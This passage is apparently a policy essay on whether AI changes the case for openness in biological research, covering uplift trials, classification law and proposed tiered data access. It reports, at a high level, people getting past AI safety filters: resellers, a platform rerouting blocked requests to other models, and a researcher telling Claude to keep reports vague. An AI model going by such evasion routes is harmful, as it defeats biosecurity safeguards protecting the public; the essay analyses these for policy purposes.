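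Smaller laboratory trials in 2025 don't settle the question. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with eight people that found no evidence of uplift, and one with ten that found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it.

The trial by Hong and colleagues was also easier in some ways than a real attack would be. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, didn't have to obtain materials, and worked on simplified versions of some tasks. But the trial may understate what AI can do, because participants could work only during the sessions and 40 percent of those with AI models never uploaded an image for advice.

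### How much have models improved since then?

The trial used mid-2025 models, which are now well out of date, and their mistakes seem to have held participants back. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. In one example, a 2025 model recommended the wrong materials and the wrong way to combine them, while a 2026 model got both right. Part of the barrier in the trial was therefore bad information, which better models can correct. Nobody has yet published a repeat of the full trial with 2026 models, so it is unclear how many more people would finish.

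The most detailed results for a recent model come from its developer. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1, biology experts gave it a median rating of 2 out of 4 for uplift, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert rated it as equal to a world-leading specialist. The model rarely produced new ideas. It also made scaling errors and sometimes presented guesses as figures. Users who knew how to challenge its advice caught more of these errors.

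Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 can't replace the rare experts a team would need to develop a new kind of biological weapon. For known weapons, the company treats the model as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training, though it acknowledges that it is hard to be sure. In August, Anthropic had been firmer about its Fable 5 model, which it said could give a malicious actor abilities they "could not find anywhere else".

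These judgments rest on small panels and on ratings that other experts might not share, and the company chose the tests. The judgments are still better evidence about current models than the 2025 laboratory trial. They suggest that these models help a trained person more than the trial implied, but make mistakes that a beginner would miss.

### The five cases in Anthropic's threat report

Trials can't show what people do with models in practice. Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support biological weapons development. The company withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm."

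| Work | What the company found |
|---|---|
| Research on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity | Its filters blocked help with a grant application. The platform the researchers used later sent such requests to other companies' models |
| Research on how avian influenza adapts to mammals | The filters confined the researcher to the company's weakest models, which gave mainly clerical help over several weeks |
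| A grant application on how viruses in the smallpox family evade immunity | A newer model drafted the whole application in about an hour. The filters allowed it because the work aimed to weaken a virus |
| A catalogue of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones | The stated aim was medical, but some of the molecules could paralyse. The filters mostly let the work through |
| Computer redesign of toxins for a national research programme | The researcher told Claude to keep descriptions vague in progress reports. The filters mostly let the work through |

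The users reached Claude from places where the company doesn't offer service, often through resellers. After the company banned the accounts used in the first case, the operator returned within days.

The cases show that trained scientists want these models for dual-use work and will evade controls to get them. They also show that a dangerous purpose is hard to recognise. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reported that Anthropic could not determine whether the research was legitimate, even with access to many of the users' conversations.

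The five cases provide much less evidence about danger. They all involve working scientists who already had skills and institutions before using Claude, so they don't show what beginners could do with it. Anthropic chose them as notable examples, and there is no comparison group to show what the scientists would have achieved without AI. Anthropic won't identify the work, so outsiders can't check its interpretation. The company also has a commercial interest in keeping resellers off its service. A search of 30 days of activity linked to what Anthropic calls adversarial state institutions found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Anthropic did not present the cases as evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent.

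### What AI does to the six premises

The Fink committee started from the premise that open exchange advances science and corrects error. AI mostly strengthens that premise. Pannu identified a shortage of high-quality data as a current limit on biological AI models, so a published dataset may now help vaccine designers its authors never had in mind. Published protocols also let people check a model's advice. The exception is a narrow set of data that could train a harmful model as well as a useful one, and Pannu supports security controls on that data.

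AI also strengthens the premise that **the same biology serves medicine, defence and attack**. If a company can read weeks of a scientist's questions and still not identify their purpose, an official who reads a grant proposal is unlikely to do better. The committee used this premise to argue against restricting information. Anthropic instead concluded that filters can't reliably separate good uses from bad ones in highly technical areas, and that it should offer its strongest biology abilities only to users it has verified, but a journal has no similar way to vet its readers.

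The knowledge is still held worldwide, but this now supports the committee's conclusion less well. Language models make it easier for unskilled readers to use the papers they can obtain. A rare new result would therefore be more useful to such readers now than in 2004, which makes keeping it secret more valuable. Restricting results that other laboratories have already published would still achieve almost nothing.

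AI weakens the claim that **the field is too large and dispersed to screen**. Companies already use automated filters to check biology questions, and a similar system could presumably flag manuscripts for a human editor. This would reduce the work of screening, but someone would still have to decide what is dangerous, and the companies' filters let three of the five cases through. AI may also increase the amount of research that needs checking. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, from the AI policy research group GovAI, predicts that more people will carry out more ambitious experiments, sometimes without proper safety support. GovAI is worried about accidents as well as attacks, and better laboratory safety would reduce accidents more than secrecy would.

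AI barely changes the premise that **universities exclude classified work**. Automation might eventually make some projects less dependent on students and postdocs, but it hasn't changed campus policies or the rules on who can see classified results.

The last premise, that **vague categories deter people from useful research**, now applies to more scientists. Pannu told Congress there is no comprehensive shared understanding of which abilities in a biological AI model are dangerous. A loosely worded rule could discourage a computer scientist who has never handled a pathogen and can't tell whether the rule covers a protein model. The July 2026 funding policy avoids some of this problem because its ban doesn't cover most research done entirely by computer.

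### Does hands-on skill still protect us?

Later writers added a seventh argument for openness. They held that a lack of hands-on skill limits misuse more than a lack of information does, because nobody can learn from a paper how healthy cells look or how to keep a sample clean. If that is right, publishing a method gives an attacker only a small part of what he needs. The Corson panel had made a similar argument about Soviet engineers in 1982. Fink's committee relied on this argument much less, because it thought basic skill in microbiology was already widespread.

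The laboratory trial partly supports this argument. Nearly everyone failed to complete the central tasks, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. But more than half of the people who had only the internet learned to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor. That result fits the 2004 committee's view of basic skill better than it fits the later argument.

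In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and other SecureBio scientists (2026) go further, arguing that the simplest path to misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills, so security officials should not rely on inexperience to stop an attacker. They base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, not a trial of their own, and their argument applies to the simplest path. The trial's central tasks were harder, which may be why most beginners failed at them.

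Machines may also take over some of the manual work. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, describes a laboratory in Shanghai where AI agents turn written requests into experiments with DNA and direct the instruments that carry them out. People built the laboratory, prepared its materials and fixed some of its failures, and the demonstrations did not involve living cells or animals. Turner notes that the Shanghai work doesn't show that a beginner could do anything dangerous with such a system. It does suggest that people who request experiments may need less skill in future.

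The need for skill also hinders some attackers more than others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, people acting alone gain mainly information from AI and still struggle to carry out the work. An organised group can pool its skills and turn the same information into practical ability. States may gain relatively less because they already have experts, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. A laboratory insider may need little help from AI because he may already have access to the materials.

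The argument from skill is therefore most convincing for a lone beginner. It was never very reassuring about trained scientists, whose main obstacle could be one missing piece of information. The published laboratory trials have tested beginners, so they don't measure how much AI would help trained scientists.

### Would classification help?

Classification can't remove what language models have already learned from the public literature. An official could classify a new government summary of old papers, but the papers would remain available and a model could produce a similar summary on request.

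Classification could do more for a new result, because an agency that classified it before publication would keep it out of journals and out of the text that companies use to train later models. Fink's committee had no reason to consider this benefit. But an agency would face the same problems as before with an unexpected result from an ordinary grant, including uncertain ownership and foreign co-authors. AI might also make partial secrecy less effective. In 2012, experts thought that a knowledgeable scientist could work out the details missing from the H5N1 papers, and a capable model might help someone with less knowledge do the same. The tests of Mythos 5.1 give some reason to doubt this, because the model was poor at producing new ideas.

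NSDD-189 doesn't cover companies that train commercial language models with their own money, so it neither protects their models from restriction nor gives agencies a way to control them. Classification wouldn't normally apply either, since the government doesn't own or control the models and didn't commission them.

The companies therefore make many access decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products use the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong biology safeguards, while organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for access to Mythos. A federal agency would need a statute to impose a similar arrangement on the unclassified results of a university project without breaching the directive.

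Federal officials have limited power to check these private decisions. In December 2025, Pannu told Congress that companies could voluntarily share their safety tests with a federal centre on AI standards, but that no federal law required them to. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reported growing calls in September for the government to review new models itself. The platform that rerouted blocked requests also showed that one company's controls have limited effect if its competitors are more permissive.

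Biological AI models are different because universities build some of them with federal grants. Such a model is plausibly a product of fundamental research, so an agency that wanted to keep it private would have to classify it or find a statute that allows the restriction. Pannu suggested that a general model for designing working viruses, if anyone builds one, might warrant a rule against releasing its code. Classification would be a clumsy way to enforce that rule, for much the same reasons that it is a clumsy way to restrict a finished paper.

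### The case that the old reasoning fails

Someone who thinks AI has overturned the 2004 reasoning can point out that the committee judged the danger of driving scientists away to be greater than the danger of publishing something harmful "at present". At the time, using a virology paper usually required years of training, which also gave people supervisors, colleagues and a career to lose. A language model supplies some of the same knowledge without any of those restraints, and each better model further weakens the "thin wall" of inexperience that Richard Danzig described.

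AI also makes it harder to decide what is safe to publish. Besides asking what a skilled reader might do with a paper, as they could in 2004, editors now have to consider what later models might do with it. They can't withdraw the paper once companies have trained on it. A model might combine many papers that each looked harmless, but the committee's seven "experiments of concern" and most journal reviews deal with one experiment or paper at a time. With biological AI models, the danger might come from a dataset that contains no instructions.

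Most evidence since 2025 points in the same direction. Models outscore virologists on practical questions, and their laboratory advice has become more accurate. Bettelheim and Owens also cite a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70 percent believed AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. The survey measures opinion, and forecasters overestimated the effect of AI in the laboratory trial. But a government that waits for clear proof of uplift may get it only after the relevant papers and data have spread.

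This argument makes a strong case for the risk but a weaker one for secrecy as the remedy. If the danger comes from combining many ordinary papers, classifying a few alarming ones would do little to reduce it. Controls on the models, or on the materials an attacker needs, would address it more directly. Pannu, for example, asked Congress to regulate companies that make synthetic DNA.

### The case that it holds

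A defender of the 2004 reasoning can answer that AI has changed how people find knowledge, but most of that knowledge is still in the existing literature, which is public. Restricting new papers would leave an attacker's model with nearly everything it has now. The largest laboratory trial found no significant gain in finished work. Experts who tested a much newer model said it saved them time but made errors. AI companies can also improve their filters without universities having to withhold results.

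Defenders can use AI too, and they have large advantages in staff, equipment and legal access to materials. *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026), in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI's potential to expand solutions deserves at least as much attention as the threat it poses. Its examples include detecting outbreaks earlier from wastewater and other data, improving diagnostic tests, managing vaccine supplies and developing better respirator filters. Several of these depend on scientists and health agencies sharing data quickly.

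While testing Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and a partner gave five PhD-level biologists 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease, each working with a specialist in language models. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The plant disease experts scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell which plans were theirs. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In a real outbreak, such a model could let a country use many more of its biologists, but only if they could read the relevant research.

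The exercise is small, and nobody had to carry out the plans. A model that helps a general microbiologist do a specialist's work could also help an attacker do it. Pannu warned that companies have too little commercial incentive to develop defensive uses of AI and said the government should consider paying for them.

Neither case shows whether attackers or defenders would be faster to put a newly published result to use. Fink's committee left that question open, and the recent trials didn't address it. On present evidence, AI gives little reason to bring back general secrecy, which would slow defenders while leaving attackers most of what they could already read. AI gives a better reason to withhold a rare new result or dataset that would add a dangerous ability, as long as people working on countermeasures can still get it.

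## Is there a workable course between open data and classified data?

Controlled access is probably a workable course for large datasets. The data holder checks each user's identity and purpose before granting access, and the data remain unclassified. Health researchers already share patient records and human genetic data this way. In February 2026, a group of biosecurity, AI and legal scholars proposed a similar system for some new data on viruses, which they would sort into five Biosecurity Data Levels. Private repositories and journals could adopt these levels without breaching NSDD-189, but a funding agency could not impose them on unclassified university research unless a statute allowed it.

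### The five levels

The proposal appeared in two papers. *Biological data governance in an age of AI*, by Bloomfield, Black and colleagues (2026), is a short policy article in *Science*. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, by Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), is a more technical workshop paper. Doni Bloomfield is a law professor at Fordham University. Jassi Pannu, the senior author of both papers, had testified to Congress on AI and biology. Michael Imperiale, who had argued after the H5N1 dispute for something between full publication and secrecy, co-wrote the *Science* article. The workshop paper has two co-authors at RAND, which had published its own study of how to govern biological training data in 2025.

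The authors think open data has served science well and should remain the rule. They would restrict only newly created data that could give an AI model a dangerous ability.

| Level | What falls in it | Access rule | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Download logs, limits on bulk copying |
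| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and stability in the environment, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | Data on spread, severity, immune evasion and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Approval of the particular use | Work inside a secure computing environment |
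| BDL-4 | Data on variants that spread more easily, do more harm or evade immunity better than known natural strains, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance | The same environment, with stricter identity checks |

The names imitate the biosafety levels that laboratories use, but the two scales are unrelated. A dataset usually reaches the upper levels because it links a virus's genes to what the virus does. The authors think biology is too complex and noisy for a model to work out that link from sequences alone. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu and several co-authors had already identified a shortage of such "functional" data as a barrier to more capable models.

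The draft is narrower than this description suggests because it lists only viral data, so a dataset on the anthrax bacterium would be BDL-0. It is also wider, because BDL-1 would cover every new genome of a seasonal influenza virus or a tomato virus. In 2004, the National Research Council objected to registering users of pathogen genomes mainly because copies were already everywhere. That objection doesn't apply to data nobody has released yet, but scientists' worry that rivals would learn what they were working on still does.

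More than 100 researchers endorsed a statement calling for some system of data access control, issued after a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) mistakenly reported that they had endorsed the later framework. The framework's five levels are its authors' own proposal, which they describe as hypotheses that need testing.

### Does leaving out data make a model less capable?

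Restricting data helps only if a model needs those data to become dangerous. The best evidence on this question comes from two groups of developers who left viral data out of their models as a precaution.

ESM3 is a model that predicts and designs proteins. Before releasing an open version, its developers removed 10.6 million sequences from the training data that resembled viral proteins or came from select agents (Hayes 2025, *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*). They then compared it with a model trained on unfiltered data with the same amount of computing. One test measured how well each model's predictions about mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 meaning a perfect match in ranking and 0 meaning no relationship.

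| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations in viral proteins (28 datasets) | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Effects of mutations in other proteins (189 datasets) | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Structures of viral proteins (accuracy score out of 1) | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The filtered model predicted viral mutations no better than a simple table of which amino acids tend to replace one another. Its other abilities hardly suffered, so the developers had removed something fairly specific. The structure score fell much less, however, which suggests that a model can learn a good deal about viral proteins from other proteins. The unfiltered model was also mediocre at predicting viral mutations, and an older statistical method beat it. The experiment shows that viral data improve predictions about viruses, but not that either version of the model could help someone design a dangerous virus.

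In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained Evo 2, a DNA model, on 9.3 trillion DNA letters from across the living world but left out viruses that infect organisms with complex cells. When they tested it on proteins from viruses that infect people, they found "no correlation" between its scores and how well the mutated proteins worked. This fits the ESM3 result but is weaker evidence for the size of the effect, because they compared Evo 2 with other models, not with an otherwise identical version trained with the missing viruses included.

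According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, such an exclusion may not last once a developer releases a model openly, because others can train it further. This is the main reason to control the data as well as the models. Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, a co-author of the proposal, told Euronews (2026) that limiting access to sensitive pathogen data might be "one of the most promising avenues for risk reduction" when developers worldwide release open models.

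Some experts, however, expect little benefit from excluding pathogen data, because methods for designing proteins often rely on unrelated or widely available data, according to *Responsible AI in biotechnology*, a review of the field. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will grow, and that the levels would need revision if models learn to generalise from plentiful ordinary data. Exclusion also has a drawback, since the most competitive AI systems are trained on all the data their developers can get, as the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) pointed out. The evidence is good enough to justify restricting a few kinds of functional data, but it is much weaker for putting checks on every viral genome.

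### Three precedents

NIH generally requires its grantees to protect the privacy of people who supply genetic data, and committees of agency staff decide who may use the data. Bloomfield and colleagues treat this system partly as a warning, because the committees can take months to decide, some applicants have found their decisions arbitrary, and scientists have little or no way to appeal.

Health records provide a more encouraging example. OpenSAFELY in England and the National COVID Cohort Collaborative in the United States let approved researchers run their code on the system's own computers, and only results that pass a check may leave. Specialists call this a trusted research environment. It avoids a difficulty that helped defeat the H5N1 distribution plan in 2012, because researchers never hold a copy of the data that they could lose or pass on. So far, these systems have handled statistical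 studies, not the training of large AI models.

The method protects a dataset that is useful only when a computer works through all of it, but it can't protect a short finding that a reader can remember and repeat, such as the unexpected result in the mousepox paper. This limit matters for the older disputes in biology.

The closest precedent in biosecurity is a paper that Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and others at Microsoft and elsewhere published in *Science* in October 2025. They used AI tools to redesign harmful proteins on a computer, then tested whether the software that screens orders for synthetic DNA would still recognise them. The software missed many of the redesigned versions. Its developers improved it, but it still missed a few. Full publication would have shown readers which designs could get through, but other specialists needed the data to improve the screening.

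The Microsoft team gave the sensitive data and code to an outside body, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) in Geneva. IBBIS divides the material into tiers by hazard. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows the material to be made public if the risk declines, and another custodian to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

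This answers two of the questions *Nature*'s editor raised after the H5N1 dispute, about who would hold withheld data and who would choose the recipients. American freedom of information law also doesn't apply, because no federal agency holds the data. But NSDD-189 does not cover a company's decision to withhold its own results, so the case is a poor guide to what an agency may require of a university.

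### Three routes and the directive's last sentence

A secure database arguably doesn't restrict the "reporting" of research, which the last sentence of NSDD-189 protects, because scientists can still publish their methods and conclusions. That argument is reasonable when the data only support a paper, but much less convincing when a laboratory collects data for others to train models on, because the dataset is then the main result. NSDD-189 also directs agencies to leave the "products" of fundamental research unrestricted, and a dataset is plainly one.

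The privacy rules for genetic data don't settle the matter either, because they protect the people who supplied the data. A biosecurity rule would restrict information to protect national security, and the directive prescribes classification for that purpose.

The quickest route would be a condition in NIH grants. Bloomfield and colleagues would prefer legislation, but they suggest that NIH could write the first rules if Congress is slow. They note that NIH acted before Congress on the protection of human subjects and the safety of genetic engineering. Both efforts began before Reagan signed the directive, and they mainly aimed to protect people from the research itself. Requiring grantees to keep BDL-3 data in a secure environment would limit what they could release, so it would conflict with the directive unless a statute authorised it. NIH could avoid the conflict by paying for a secure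 environment and inviting grantees to use it, or by declining to fund the collection of the most dangerous data. But a grant condition wouldn't cover privately funded laboratories, and Bloomfield and colleagues regard the same omission as a serious gap in existing biosafety rules.

A new statute would fit the directive's exception. Under the proposal, Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write rules for every scientist regardless of funding. NIH wouldn't run the system permanently under the proposal, because it pays for much of the research it would be judging. Congress could also protect the stored data from freedom of information requests, which NIH couldn't do through a grant. The main legal difficulty would be the First Amendment. A statute covering only federally funded data would be easier to defend, but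 like a grant condition, it would leave out data produced without federal funding.

Repositories, journals and private funders could act without waiting for Congress, since the directive binds only federal agencies. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines against epidemic diseases, plans to base access to its data platform on dual-use risk. Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a similar scheme for AI tools in a January 2026 report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. They set out four levels of risk, with checks on users matched to each level. A developer could, for example, let people use a risky model through an online service without giving them the model itself.

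Voluntary rules work only if people follow them even when they have reasons not to. A scientist who dislikes one repository's rules can post her data in another. Open release also helps academic careers, according to *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees. Those committees took years to give credit for open software, and the author doubts most would value a restricted release in the same way.

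The federal government runs some repositories itself. GenBank, the main American archive of genetic sequences, is run by NIH. If NIH required GenBank's users to identify themselves, it would be changing the terms of its own service, and scientists could still post their sequences elsewhere. NIH would need a statute to forbid them from doing that, because the ban would restrict their reporting.

### One dataset and one request

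Suppose Congress has passed such a statute and the board has adopted the draft levels. A university laboratory with an NIH grant plans to measure how thousands of natural variants of a respiratory virus respond to antibodies from vaccinated people, in order to learn when a vaccine needs updating.

The principal investigator has to classify the data before she collects them. The virus belongs to a family that infects people, and the measurements will link genetic differences to immune evasion, so the dataset is BDL-3. Sequences alone would be BDL-1. The dataset would be BDL-4 if it covered variants that evade immunity better than known natural strains and the virus's family were likely to cause a human pandemic. A committee at her university or in her region reviews her choice by a fixed deadline, and she can appeal to an independent body.

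A team at another university then asks for the data. It wants to train a model that predicts which vaccine designs will keep working as the virus changes. Under the draft, its request would go roughly like this:

1. The researchers and their university prove who they are and sign an agreement that limits them to a project in the public interest. They may also need training in biosecurity.
2. The operator of the secure environment reviews what they intend to do with the data.
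3. The team sends in its code and trains the model on isolated computers next to the data. The system logs each job and looks for unusual behaviour, and it may contain false records that reveal an intruder.
4. A reviewer checks whatever the team wants to take out. Summary statistics can leave. The trained model itself probably can't if the data are hazardous enough, though its developers might let others query it inside the environment.
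5. The team publishes its findings, and other scientists can apply to run the same analysis.

Controlled access is far less restrictive than classification. Nobody needs a security clearance, graduate students can write theses, and the paper appears in a journal. But readers can't simply download the data or the model, so a scientist who suspects a mistake has to apply for access before she can check.

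Data held back from open release may lose the fundamental research exclusion, so a foreign postdoc on either team might also need an export licence to see some of it, even after the operator had approved her. The authors don't discuss this problem. Congress would have to address it in the statute, or a system meant to keep foreign researchers involved could exclude some of them.

The draft also doesn't cover surprising results. If the laboratory found that one of its natural variants was much more dangerous than expected, it might need to raise the dataset's level after several teams had already used it. Early classification has the same weakness under NSDD-189.

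### Delay in an outbreak

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response? (2026)*, a later University of Virginia commentary, applies the levels to the start of the pandemic. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020, and within weeks laboratories worldwide were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that research might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

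Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on a pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, and suggest in their *Science* article that expert panels could grant such exceptions. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the COVID-19 outbreak would become, and a panel might not yet have met. WHO also emphasises that countries need to share pathogen genomes to detect epidemics in the first place.

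An automatic rule would work better than a panel. For example, data on any newly detected human virus could stay open until the board decided otherwise, which would remove most of the delay. But researchers would also want older restricted data on the virus's relatives, and once the board had released those data, it couldn't make them secret again when the outbreak ended.

### Vague borders and small laboratories

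Bloomfield and colleagues criticise earlier dual-use policies for asking scientists whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious, and they want rules that leave little room for local judgment. Yet their own definitions of the restricted levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to enable an AI system to learn certain patterns or properties. A virologist is no better placed to predict what a future model will learn than a biosafety committee is to predict an experiment's result.

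They answer that the board would turn the draft into a list of virus families, data types and quantities that a scientist could look up. Such a list would help a great deal, as the select agent list does, but nobody has written it yet. NTI describes the breadth of the controls as an open question, including whether they should cover only human pathogens. A short list would be clear but would miss things, and the board would have to keep updating it as models improved.

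Cost is a more practical objection. A secure environment needs enough computing power to train AI models, and few small laboratories could build one. The authors propose that Congress pay for a shared platform, which could then charge usage fees to cover its running costs. The fees could still exclude poorer groups unless the platform waived them. Some of the proposed safeguards are also immature. The authors concede that hidden marks in biological data are hard to preserve when the data are edited, and that keeping data masked throughout a research project may be impossible. A simpler system with good identity checks and logs would be cheaper and might provide most of the benefit.

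### Copies abroad

The Fink committee's point that biological knowledge is held worldwide applies less to large functional datasets. These are expensive to produce, and American laboratories generate most of the data that would fall in the upper levels, according to the summary of a podcast interview (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield 2026, *Scaling Laws*). Restricting new data at the source could therefore delay their spread, but it would not affect data that are already public.

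The delay would depend on other countries. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every nation with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, and expect agreement to be difficult. A government could also build its own datasets and keep them private. *The time window before biological AI spreads*, a July 2026 article, warns that outsiders can't easily judge what models trained on such data can do. American controls might keep dangerous data from a small group that relies on public databases, but they would do little to stop a state with its own virologists.

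### A new name for "sensitive but unclassified"?

A Biosecurity Data Level is an official label for unclassified information that some people may not see. Scientists fought such labels after 2001 because agencies wouldn't define them, and the problem could return if each agency drew up its own version of the levels. Agencies' agreements on the use of biological data are already incompatible, and Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, recommended replacing them with a single tiered framework. The government could do that without a statute for data it holds, but would need one for results that belong to university scientists.

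The proposed levels are meant to avoid the faults of the old label. The board would publish its definitions, committees would have to decide by a deadline, and scientists could appeal. Most of these protections depend on legislation. If an agency adopted the levels on its own without the deadlines and appeals, scientists would have good reason to treat them as "sensitive but unclassified" under another name.

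Even the full proposal protects scientists less than classification does in one respect, because it sets no end date for the restriction on a particular dataset. Under the proposal, the board would regularly revisit its rules. Congress could also require an end date for each restriction and let the board renew it if the board could still explain the danger.
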